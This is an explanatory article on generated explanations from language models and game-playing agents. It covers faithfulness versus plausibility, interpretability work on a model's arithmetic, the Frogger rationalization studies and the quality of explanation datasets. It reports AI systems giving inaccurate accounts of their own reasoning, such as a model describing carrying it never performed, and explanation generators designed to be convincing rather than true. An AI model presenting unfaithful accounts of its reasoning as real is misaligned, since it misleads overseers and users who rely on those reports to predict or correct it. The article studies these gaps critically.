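# Natural-language explanations from sequence-to-sequence models, and how they can be useful without being true

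## What does a generated explanation claim, and in what sense can it be false?

In machine learning, a natural-language explanation is a reason that a model writes in ordinary sentences for an answer, such as a label, a choice or an action. A program that sorts film reviews may label one "negative" and add that the acting was terrible. A chatbot may add two numbers and then describe how it added them. Researchers have built such systems since at least 2016, and the large language models behind today's chatbots will write a reason for almost any answer when asked. Researchers also call these reasons free-text explanations, or self-explanations when the same model produced the answer.

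The reasons tend to read well, but it is harder to determine whether they are true, partly because they can be true of two different things. A reader could take the remark about the acting as a claim about the film or about the program, and it can be accurate about one and wrong about the other.

### How a model writes a reason

Most of these systems are sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that take one sequence of tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and produce another. Given an input x₁, …, x_T, the network computes a probability for every token that could come first in the output, and the program picks one. The program then feeds that token back in, and the network computes probabilities for the next one, so the i-th token depends on the whole input and on the output tokens before it: p(yᵢ | x₁, …, x_T, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁). This repeats until the program picks a special end marker.

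Such a network needs very little change to write reasons as well. In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang, Roberts and colleagues trained a network to output "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" instead of just "negative" for a review containing the words "we both thought the acting was terrible". The network predicts the reason token by token, as it predicts the answer. They added no new part to the network, and no separate component traces the computation that led to "negative" and produces a description of it.

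In that example the answer comes first, so the reason cannot have influenced it, though it might still correctly describe what did. Other systems write the reason first, so the answer can depend on it.

An older way to explain an answer is to mark words in the input, which is called a highlight. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) compares highlights with free-text explanations on an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another. One sentence reads "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track"; in the other, the dog runs around his yard. The correct label is "contradiction". A highlight can only pick out words from those two sentences. The free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", supplies the knowledge that connects them.

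Highlighting words in the input cannot express some reasons. Narang and colleagues cite the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" means the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters and not the other way round, but that reason does not appear anywhere in the sentence. A written explanation can state it. Highlighted words also make no claim about the world until someone interprets them, whereas "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is a claim about race tracks that is true or false regardless of what any model does.

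### Two claims in one sentence

Suppose a model identifies a bird in a photograph and writes that it is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes. This could mean that red eyes are good evidence that the bird is a Western Grebe, which is a claim about the bird, or that the model used the red eyes to identify it, which is a claim about the model.

The example comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), which distinguishes the readings. It calls an account of how the network reaches its output an "introspection" explanation; for the grebe, this might mention a high activation in one of the network's filters. It calls the remark about red eyes a "justification". Hendricks and colleagues built their system to write justifications, arguing that these may be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*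 (2017) uses the word in the same way: a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone made it. However, a user who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which reading the builders intended.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. For example, a sugar tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she then defends the tax by pointing to obesity, she gives a good reason for it, but not the reason she acted on. The parallel with a language model is close but imperfect, because the claim about the model requires only that the factor named in the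 explanation produced the output, not that the model has motives. The encyclopedia also recognises reasons that explain an act without favouring it or having motivated anyone.

An explanation's claim about the subject fails if the stated reason is untrue or has no bearing on the answer. Its claim about the model fails if the explanation includes a factor that played no part in the model's answer or leaves out one that mattered.

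Real cases of the second failure are hard to establish because someone has to find out what the model did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the network, graphed which internal features influenced which, and then suppressed some of those features in the real model to check whether its output changed as expected from the graphs. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate total, while the other used a memorised table to find the last digit (6 and 9 give 5), and the two combined to produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

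That explanation is correct as a lesson in arithmetic but mostly wrong as a report on the model. The model does look up 6 + 9 much as a schoolchild would, but the carrying has no counterpart in the steps the researchers traced. The mismatch probably arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums without such a guide, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work.

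The same model's reasoning can also be accurate. On a problem that required √0.64, it wrote that it took the square root of 64 as one of its steps, and the graph shows that it did. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and it can miss computations.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The explanation is false about birds, because penguins can't fly. But if the model also answers "yes" for penguins, the explanation fits its behaviour and may accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The fit doesn't prove this, since the model could have reached the same answers another way. If the model answers "no" for penguins, the explanation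 is wrong about both birds and the model.

| Explanation | True of the subject? | True of the model? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 is 0.8 because √64 is 8 | Yes | Yes | Computes √64 on the way to the answer |
| 36 + 59 is 95: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens | Yes | No | Estimates the total and looks up the last digit |
| Eagles can fly because all birds can fly | No | Yes | Applies the rule to every bird, penguins included |
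| Eagles can fly because all birds can fly | No | No | Answers "no" for penguins |

The answer is correct in all four rows, so a correct answer doesn't show whether either claim is true. Nor does a wrong one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may get something wrong and still accurately describe the reasoning that led it there.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

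Research on explanations has two standard terms that do not map neatly onto this table. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness is therefore the truth of the claim about the model. Plausibility depends on the reader, though people often confuse it with the truth of the claim about the subject. "All birds can fly" is false, but it can convince a reader who isn't thinking of penguins. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a medical example in which a layperson may find an explanation full of technical terms convincing, while a doctor sees flawed reasoning.

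Researchers use "plausibility" in somewhat different ways. Chen and colleagues, for example, count factual correctness as part of it, whereas under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, a convincing but false explanation is plausible.

Plausibility and faithfulness do not imply each other. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. It explains a prediction by the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which reassures a physician, but the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the last visit or the day of the week of the appointment. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful one would have cited the day of the week, which no physician would have found a convincing reason for the prediction, and so it would have been useful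 as a reason to doubt the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also give a structural reason to expect the gap. Training a text generator on reasons that people have written makes it more likely to produce sentences that people would write, but doesn't guarantee that those sentences match what happened in the model.

Plausibility and faithfulness are distinct, but they can be related in practice. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change, then checked whether it did. Larger models passed this check more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and their explanations also agreed better with the reasons people gave. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) likewise found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness scores on two datasets, though the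 sample was small and GPT-4o judged plausibility. Such a correlation can help a developer choose a model, but it gives a reader little help in judging an individual explanation, which may be convincing yet unfaithful.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees, as the half-right account of 36 + 59 suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information about the model, so requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out every readable explanation. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, and that the available tests of faithfulness are proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

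### What an explanation can be useful for

"Faithful enough" raises the matter of use, and people want quite different things from an explanation:

- Predicting the model, that is, knowing what it will answer on inputs nobody has tried yet. Someone who has read "all birds can fly" has a guess ready about penguins.
- Catching the model's errors. A physician who learns that an epilepsy score depends on the day of the week can throw the score out.
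- Learning about the subject, as a student does who wants to know why 5! is 120.
- Improving the model's accuracy. Developers use human explanations as extra training material, or have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and neither use needs a human reader.
- Satisfying the reader. Hendricks and colleagues expected people to be more inclined to trust a system that can justify its output.

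Whether an explanation is useful depends on which of these purposes it serves, and the purposes do not all need the same kind of truth. Agarwal and colleagues use the example of the student. A language model may have memorised the value of 5!, and a faithful explanation would report that but teach the student nothing. The line 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 shows the student how to calculate it, whether or not the model multiplied anything. They conclude that students need plausible explanations and doctors need faithful ones. The claim about students seems slightly off, because a mistaken derivation can also be plausible, and the student needs a true claim about the subject.

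An explanation can help users catch errors even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each answer by colouring the words that supposedly drove it. When the answer is right, the system colours random content words; when the answer is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users would do better with this system because coloured punctuation would signal a wrong answer, yet every explanation misstates what drove the model. The system would score well in an experiment that measured only users' success, but that score would not show whether its explanations were faithful.

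Separating the two claims also helps with an apparent conflict in what Herrewijnen and colleagues say. They hold that self-explanations can be "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", meaning that they can help people decide and act, but also that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. These views can both be true if the actions depend on different claims. A doctor who treats the explanation as an argument can check it against the patient's test results, and needs only the claim about the subject. If she instead accepts the model's diagnosis because the stated reasoning sounds right, she also relies on the claim about the model.

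An explanation that serves one purpose may fail at another. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. Chen and colleagues count this explanation as coherent and factually correct, so it might well satisfy a reader and teach them something. It would also lead the reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, GPT-4 said it is not. In Chen and colleagues' tests, explanations that people rated as more plausible did not help people predict the model's other answers any better.

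## Why teach a machine to give the reasons a person would give?

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), a team based mainly at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave a game-playing program a running commentary in the words a human player might use for the same moves. They called this method AI rationalization. They wrote that the commentary "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process" behind the moves, although most developers would count it as a failure if their system's explanations did not match the way it works.

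The bird classifier that Hendricks and colleagues built a year earlier also generated justifications rather than descriptions of how it reached its decisions. The 2017 paper added the argument that people can manage without such descriptions from a machine, because they often manage without them when they talk to each other.

### Translating moves into reasons

The program plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a road full of cars and then a river, jumping from log to log. It learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It learns to estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring in a given situation, and favours the move with the highest estimate, called a Q-value. An accurate explanation of almost any move would therefore be "this action had the highest Q-value", which tells a layperson very little. Ehsan and colleagues chose Frogger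 partly because programs like this do not learn to play it as people do.

The researchers treated explanation as translation from the record of the game into English. Twelve people from three continents played while thinking aloud, used a service to transcribe their recordings, and matched their remarks to their moves. This gave 225 actions paired with reasons. From these the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces sentences like the players' for a given situation. Each rule depends on a triple (s₁, a, s₂), where s₁ is the state of the board and the frog's position before the move, a is the move, and s₂ is the state afterwards.

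The researchers ran the grammar over every possible triple on a map, set aside a fifth of the results for testing, and used the rest to train an encoder-decoder network, a kind of sequence-to-sequence model, to turn each triple into a sentence. To score each of the network's sentences, they found the most similar sentence the grammar could produce and counted a match if that sentence came from the same rule as the test sentence. They discarded the network's sentences that were not close enough to anything in the grammar. For comparison, they scored a method that always used the map's most common rule and one that picked sentences at random.

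| Share of the map filled with cars or logs | Network | Most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The paper calls these figures accuracy, but they measure agreement with the grammar, which comes from what twelve people said about their own play. A score of 0.80 means that the network usually gives the kind of reason that the grammar gives for that situation. Even a network with a perfect score would only produce what a person might have said. Neither the network's input nor the scoring uses the program's Q-values. The input also includes s₂, the board after the move, which the program had not yet seen when it moved.

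### What people liked about the reasons

In a second experiment, 53 adults recruited online imagined living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food across a dangerous field. The field was a version of the game Frogger with new graphics. Participants watched three robots make identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot spoke the network's sentences, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical utility values. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfied they were with each one's way of expressing itself. The first robot received the most first places and the numerical one the most last places. All the differences were statistically significant.

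Because the robots behaved identically, the ranking must reflect how they expressed themselves. The result shows that people prefer reasons to announcements and bare numbers. But none of the robots gave an accurate explanation in plain words, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer invented reasons to true ones.

The participants' comments suggest that they took the sentences as reports of the robot's workings. One praised the robot for showing "what it's doing and why", and another felt able to get into its mind. A third wrote, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot." The researchers had not tested whether the sentences gave anyone access to those workings. For future work, they suggested adding more and more errors to find out how inaccurate the sentences could become before people lost confidence.

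In their next study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained their model on the players' own words. Their version of Frogger paused for ten seconds after each move, switched on the player's microphone and transcribed the explanation, which the player could correct immediately or during a replay at the end. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves.

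The researchers trained two versions of the network. The "focused-view" version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is about as much as a Q-learning program needs to play well. The "complete-view" version received the whole board, with about a fifth of the squares blanked out at random to keep it from learning from coincidences. For the same step to the right, the focused-view network generated the explanation that the frog had to avoid cars to its left and in front. The complete-view network generated the explanation that the frog wanted to be more central, to have more time to react to cars from either side. Both reasons are sensible, but the first concerns cars already there and the second concerns cars that might come. Since the move was the same, the difference must come from the networks.

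In the first of two rating studies, 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each move came with three reasons: one from one of two networks, the player's reason that three researchers had agreed was best, and one drawn at random from the players' remarks. Participants rated each reason on a five-point scale for whether it gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human, justified the action and helped them understand the character's behavior. Both networks' reasons scored well above the random ones and below the best human ones.

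Another 65 people compared the two networks directly. Most said the complete-view reasons gave them more confidence in the agent (48 to 15). They also preferred this style for a robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

All of these ratings measure plausibility in a broad sense. Even the question about understanding measures whether people felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they could predict the next move. The ratings could not have measured faithfulness to a program, because human players made the five moves in the videos. The researchers fed those moves to the networks and showed people the sentences the networks produced.

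Yet participants described uses that would require the stated reason to be the real one. One said that knowing the agent's plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier". Another wanted to know the steps that led to a mistake in order to "fix a problem within that reasoning". The style they preferred, the complete view, is probably less faithful than the focused view when the player is a Q-learning program with a narrow view of the game. Looking back on the project in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) wrote that the focused view reflects what the agent considers, and that they had expected the complete view to bring in information the algorithm does not consider. For example, a complete-view explanation could mention a truck that had no influence on the move.

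By 2019 the researchers had also renamed their method from "rationalization" to "rationale generation", because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses for something controversial and because they wanted to signal that agency lies with the person interpreting the explanation, not the machine producing it. The second reason is less convincing, since people can't interpret a sentence well if they don't know how it came about. The new name also came with a larger claim. In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues said that rationalizations must give some insight into what the agent is doing, while in 2019 they said that rationales give insight into why it made a decision. Neither paper tested whether the explanations gave people that insight.

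### The argument from human conversation

The case for AI rationalization includes some practical points. Sentences like these are easy for non-experts to read, they may build rapport, and a network can produce them fast enough for people and machines working together in real time. Ehsan and colleagues accept that other methods may have to supplement them where accuracy matters. But the main argument is an analogy with people, which one can set out as follows:

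1. People often give reasons that do not report what led them to act.
2. Other people still gain from hearing those reasons.
3. So people can gain from a machine's reasons even when these do not report what led it to act.

The original wording of the second step is weaker: we accept other people's rationalizations as giving some insight into their minds. People accept many uninformative things, so this step needs its own evidence.

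In a well-known psychology paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments that compared what influenced people's judgments or behaviour with what people said had influenced them. They concluded that people often cannot report such influences correctly.

One of these experiments, which Bem and McConnell published in 1970, tested whether people notice that they have changed their minds. It used a standard procedure in which people state their view on a topic and later write an essay against it. People tend to move towards the view they argued for if they feel they chose freely to write the essay, but not if they feel forced. At the end, Bem and McConnell also asked people what their view had been when they first stated it a week earlier. People in the control group remembered correctly. Those whose views had shifted said they had held their new view all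 along, so they could hardly have explained a change they did not know had happened.

If people can't observe these processes, Nisbett and Wilson propose, their fluent answers to "why?" come from general theories about what causes what. When asked why they did something, people pick a cause that would plausibly lead to such an act. Their answers are therefore accurate when the real cause was noticeable and is one people would expect to have that effect.

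Some researchers think this picture is exaggerated. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers of the earlier paper's most famous study, about choosing stockings, have confused a decision process, which people may be able to introspect, with the psychological causes of that process. This distinction may support the case for introspection, but it does little to show that people's explanations are accurate, because someone who asks "why?" usually wants the causes.

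Dahl and Waltzer challenge this more directly, arguing that invented reasons are rare. In their first study, 81% of people said it would be wrong to push one person to his death to save five others, and nearly half of those interviewed reasoned that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In a second study, the person to be pushed had tried to kill the five, and only 27% said pushing him was wrong. The reason people had given did affect their judgment. So the first step holds for some acts but not others, and a listener usually can't tell which kind an act is.

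The theory also raises a problem for the analogy. A network trained on players' remarks learns something like the players' shared theory of why one moves in Frogger. That theory can be right about people because it developed around people, but it will be right about a program that learned the game differently only where the program responds to the same things. The program probably responds to cars, since any successful player has to avoid them, but it is much less certain that it moves to be "more central".

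### Invented reasons as useful fictions

The best support for the second step came after the first Frogger papers. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalization as acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. He argues that this can improve a person's later thinking even though those beliefs and desires did not cause the act.

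Cushman starts from the fact that instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what people do, and that natural selection, experience and culture have shaped these to be useful. Suppose someone recoils from a snake by instinct, without any belief about snakes. If she then decides she did it because snakes are dangerous, she is wrong about why she recoiled, but she acquires a true belief. She can use that belief where the instinct gives no guidance, such as when deciding where to camp. Cushman calls the explanation a "useful fiction".

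The method works only if she makes up sensible beliefs. "Snakes shoot crossbows" would also explain why she recoiled. Cushman suggests that people choose between such candidates roughly as Bayes' rule recommends:

P(belief | act) ∝ P(act | belief) × P(belief)

The first factor on the right is how likely the act would be if she held the belief, and it is high for both candidate beliefs. The second is how likely the belief was given everything else she knows, and it rules out the belief about crossbows.

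An observer can benefit in the same way. In Cushman's example, pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain seafood because of a taboo. A newcomer who assumes they think it is dangerous may misread their motives but still learn something true, since most of the forbidden species are toxic. An actor's made-up reason can also help the people who hear it. "Eat these cookies" is bad advice for a person with a peanut allergy, but "I eat these cookies because I love the peanuts in them" lets that person decide to avoid them.

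In all of these examples, the useful part is the claim about the subject, such as snakes, fish or cookies. The claim about why the person acted may be false. The examples therefore give the second step some support, but only for claims about the subject.

The journal published the article together with many replies, and several dispute that the fictions are useful on average:

- Altay and Mercier argue that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. In experiments they cite, asking people to justify a choice led them to choose worse but more defensible options. It made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise and people in the United States less likely to.
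- D'Cruz points to rationalizations that begin in wishful thinking, such as a scientist who decides that her critics cannot grasp her original ideas. She then plans her career around a false belief.
- Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and that its main advantage is to make people more predictable partners.
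- *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* accepts that rationalization may help in some areas, but this reply (2020) calls it an over-reach to conclude that it is mostly right on average.
- Dennett (2020) and six co-authors broadly accept the phrase "useful fiction", but find it unclear how far the beliefs and desires are themselves fictional and in what way they are useful.

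Dahl and Waltzer went back to the original interviews behind the Fijian example and found that most of the mothers did believe the seafood was risky, so they may have been acting on their reasons.

Cushman responded by separating two kinds of rationalization. The self-serving kind makes the person look good and tends to damage reasoning, while the self-benefitting kind extracts information and tends to improve it. He accepted that laboratory effects are small. In one study, people who were tricked into thinking they had chosen a holiday destination then rated it higher by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. But he argued that there was nothing to learn from those choices, because the experimenters had assigned them at random. That defence is reasonable, but it also means the standard experiments do not test his idea. He left it to future experiments to determine whether and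 how often the self-benefitting kind occurs.

### A commentator that does not steer

The conclusion of the Frogger argument doesn't follow from its first two steps alone, because people, unlike the machine, often come to believe the reasons they make up, and those reasons then affect what they do. After people choose between two things they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, they value the chosen one more and are more likely to choose it again. So a reason that was false for the first choice may be partly true for the next.

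Reputation has a similar effect. Altay and Mercier note that people who give a reason commit themselves to it, and lose credibility if they later act against it. A colleague who says she left a meeting early because she always collects her son on Tuesdays may be making an excuse, but she will now find it awkward to stay late next Tuesday.

The Frogger program has neither link. One system picks the moves and another writes the sentences, and nothing passes from the sentences back to the Q-values. If the network writes that the frog is keeping to the centre, the program doesn't become more likely to keep it there on the next move. The sentence creates no commitment, and the program has no reputation to lose. Systems that write a reason first, then base their answer on it, are closer to the human case because the reason can at least affect the answer.

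Disagreeing with an explanation is also pointless when it comes from a network separate from the program that acts. Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe a woman, Dana, who receives $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that the cashier is a fool who once sold her a damp newspaper, and keeps the money. If someone refutes this, she will look for another excuse, because her real motive is the money. She could eventually be shamed into giving it back, but refuting the Frogger network's reason for a move does not change how the program plays.

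The argument still holds for learning from an observer's interpretation. A well-trained program's moves contain information about the game, much as a food taboo can contain information about fish. A network that has learned what human players know might put some of that information into words. If the explanation is that the middle log will not arrive in time, a viewer can check this against the board and may become a better player, even if something else made the program jump. For this to work, the move has to be good and the explanation has to be true of the game. The network cannot ensure that the move is good. As Cushman points out, a person who jumps away from a rubber snake can dismiss the jump as a false alarm, but the network will produce a reason for a blunder just as it does for a good move.

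The sentences might also help people predict the program, to a limited extent. People can often predict a thermostat by pretending that it wants the room to be warm. Similarly, a viewer who thinks that the frog "wants" to avoid cars will often be right about where it goes next. But most viewers would assume this without the sentences, and the more specific reasons are the most likely to be wrong about the program.

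The Frogger studies therefore support a narrower conclusion than their authors drew. People enjoy these explanations and gain confidence from them. They might also learn about the game from them, but nobody tested whether they do. The studies give no grounds for using the explanations to predict or repair the program, as several participants wanted to do.

### Second thoughts about trust

Two members of the team, Ehsan and Riedl, later became more cautious about confidence as a goal. In 2020 they noted that designers who want trust tend to push users towards finding an explanation plausible and accepting it. They called this a viable route but questioned whether it should be the only one, since generated explanations will sometimes be wrong. In their example, a hospital system decides the order in which radiologists look at cases. A bad ordering could mean a late report or an overlooked trauma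 patient, so explanations that encourage some scepticism might be better.

A year later, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) described a case in which an explanation unintentionally misled people. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, they use the title phrase for harmful effects that designers neither plan nor foresee, unlike "dark patterns", which are deliberate tricks. In their study, people with and without a background in AI watched three robots carry supplies across a field of boulders and lava. One robot's explanation was a display of its Q-values, with no labels identifying the numbers or the moves they belonged to.

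Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. People who knew about AI associated mathematics with logical thinking. They judged this robot more intelligent even though they found it the hardest to understand, and many expected to use the numbers later to diagnose or predict its behaviour. Q-values could not have helped them much, because they give the robot's rating of each action but not the reasons for it. People without an AI background thought the numbers must be a sign of intelligence because they were so hard to understand.

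Unlike the Frogger sentences, these numbers came directly from the robot's decision-making, so an explanation can be accurate and still create false confidence. Disliking an explanation doesn't protect people from this either. The numerical robot came last for satisfaction in the 2017 study, but here a very similar robot impressed people with its intelligence.

Ehsan and Riedl doubt that designers can eliminate such pitfalls, partly because some may appear only once people start using an explanation. They recommend studies with more varied users, training for designers and users, and explanations that make people stop and think. They suggest, for example, asking users what-if questions to show them how the system's decision could vary. The answers would have to come from the system that makes the decisions, since a network trained on players' remarks can only produce what a player might say.

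## What do the human explanations used for training record?

The Frogger players explained moves they had made themselves. The people who wrote two of the best-known explanation corpora instead received a question and its correct answer, and had to say why the answer was correct.

### Reasons for a label already given

The larger corpus, *e-SNLI* (2018), builds on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. The first sentence of each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. The second, the hypothesis, comes from a crowd worker who never saw the photo. For e-SNLI, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to add a reason to every pair.

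Each worker saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label, and then wrote a reason. The reason had to use at least half of the highlighted words and add others, because the researchers wanted a sentence that connected them. They also wanted the reason to make sense on its own, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". For example, one worker explained why the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a hypothesis in which an adult walks away empty-handed by writing that holding a stick implies using hands.

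Some of the 6,325 workers used templates instead of writing real explanations. A common one was "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair without explaining it. Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, searched the corpus for texts fewer than ten edits away from one, and collected new explanations for the 11% that matched. They then graded a sample of 1,000 by hand, with partial credit for incomplete reasons, and found a final error rate of 9.62%. The rate was higher for entailment (19.55%), partly because there is little to say when the hypothesis almost repeats the premise. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) gives an example where the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival, and the explanation is "The men are attending the festival."

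Roughly nine tenths of the corpus is right by its makers' standard, which is whether the text justifies the label. The explanations give reasons why a label is right, written by people who already knew that it was. No model took part, so the corpus doesn't record why a model chose a label.

Suppose that two networks trained on the corpus both label the stick pair "contradiction". One infers that holding a stick requires a hand, while the other has only learned that "empty-handed" often appears in contradictions. Training pushes both towards the same sentence about hands. That sentence would be a faithful explanation only from the first network, but training does not distinguish between the two.

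The corpus doesn't record how people choose labels either, since the workers didn't choose the labels they explained. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a worker who doubts the label can offer only a hypothesis or a guess. They recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least asking whether the explainer agrees with the label. That would help, but Tan argues that people can often label things without knowing why the label is right, just as most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key but few can explain why. People will also explain incorrect labels when asked, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how anyone chose the correct label.

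### Can a model fake an explanation as easily as a label?

Camburu and colleagues did find one advantage of explanations over labels. Earlier research had shown that a network could label 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, when guessing would get about a third. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use different words for different labels. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" mostly in entailments.

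To see whether explanations have the same weakness, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict the label and another to write the explanation, both from the hypothesis alone. On the first 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second network's explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. They concluded that it is about ten times harder to produce a correct explanation from such patterns than a correct label.

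That ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because guessing gets about 33 labels in 100 right and almost no explanations. Even the researchers' networks that read both sentences got only about 35% to 64% of explanations right. Still, explaining a contradiction is difficult without knowing what the hypothesis contradicts, so a correct explanation is fairly good evidence that the network used the premise to write it.

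An explanation that draws on the premise is evidence that the network used the premise to write it, but much weaker evidence that the label depended on the premise. In one SNLI pair, the premise says a dog is carrying an object in the snow, and the hypothesis says a dog is asleep in its dog house. A network could predict "contradiction" from the word "asleep" and use the premise only afterwards, to write that a dog cannot carry things in its sleep.

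### Bad explanations and their replacements

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other corpus, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations). It adds reasons to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends (the correct answer is "have fun"). Each question went to a single worker, who saw the correct answer and was asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the correct answer from the dataset, not a model's prediction.

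The automatic checks only required a worker to highlight at least one word, write at least four, and not just copy the question or an answer. Narang and colleagues noticed that many of the resulting explanations are nonsense. For a question about what a little girl thought boys had, the answer is "cooties" and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications".

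Slips like these are common. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that in version 1.11 of the corpus, "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation given for 529 different answers, probably because one worker kept pasting it. "Health complications" appears 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together, these account for 1,185 of 10,962 explanations, or more than one in ten.

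Most of the others are not much use either. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted the 1,221 explanations in the part of the corpus set aside for checking models, and found that 88.45% added no background knowledge that would help with the question. About half of these only gave the answer away. For example, the explanation for a question about where to find a cheap book was "discount shop retail shop".

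Models pick up these faults. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, reproduced the line about rivers, including the misspelling, when its prompt contained CoS-E examples.

*Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021) introduced ECQA, a replacement for CoS-E. Annotators at a private firm wrote down facts that support the correct answer and facts that rule out the others, then combined them into a paragraph. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." The ECQA explanation describes a frisbee as a plastic disc made for skimming through the air and adds that it ends up on a roof or in a tree only after play. ECQA explanations average about 50 words, compared with 7 for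 CoS-E, and judges preferred them overall in 92% of comparisons.

The better explanations also make the answer easier to guess. In a test by Sun and colleagues, people who saw the answer options and an explanation, but not the question, picked the correct answer 43% of the time with CoS-E and 78% with ECQA. Despite their higher quality, ECQA's explanations still don't describe a model's reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues say they explain the correct answer in a "model oblivious fashion".

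### Other tasks, and advice on collecting explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović's review covers 65 datasets, nearly all of them in English. Those with free-text explanations include science exam questions, algebra problems, phishing emails and social media posts that may imply a prejudice. Ten also include visual material. One contains explanations of how a self-driving car behaves, another contains explanations of what the people in a picture are doing, and a third contains the Frogger remarks.

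Assembling a dataset of explanations automatically can introduce errors. One image dataset reuses e-SNLI but replaces the captions with the original photos. The people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen those photos. As a result, many labels no longer fit. Wiegreffe and Marasović contrast this with VCR, a dataset of questions about images. Its workers had to pass an exam, received feedback every 48 hours, and wrote the question, the answer and the reason themselves.

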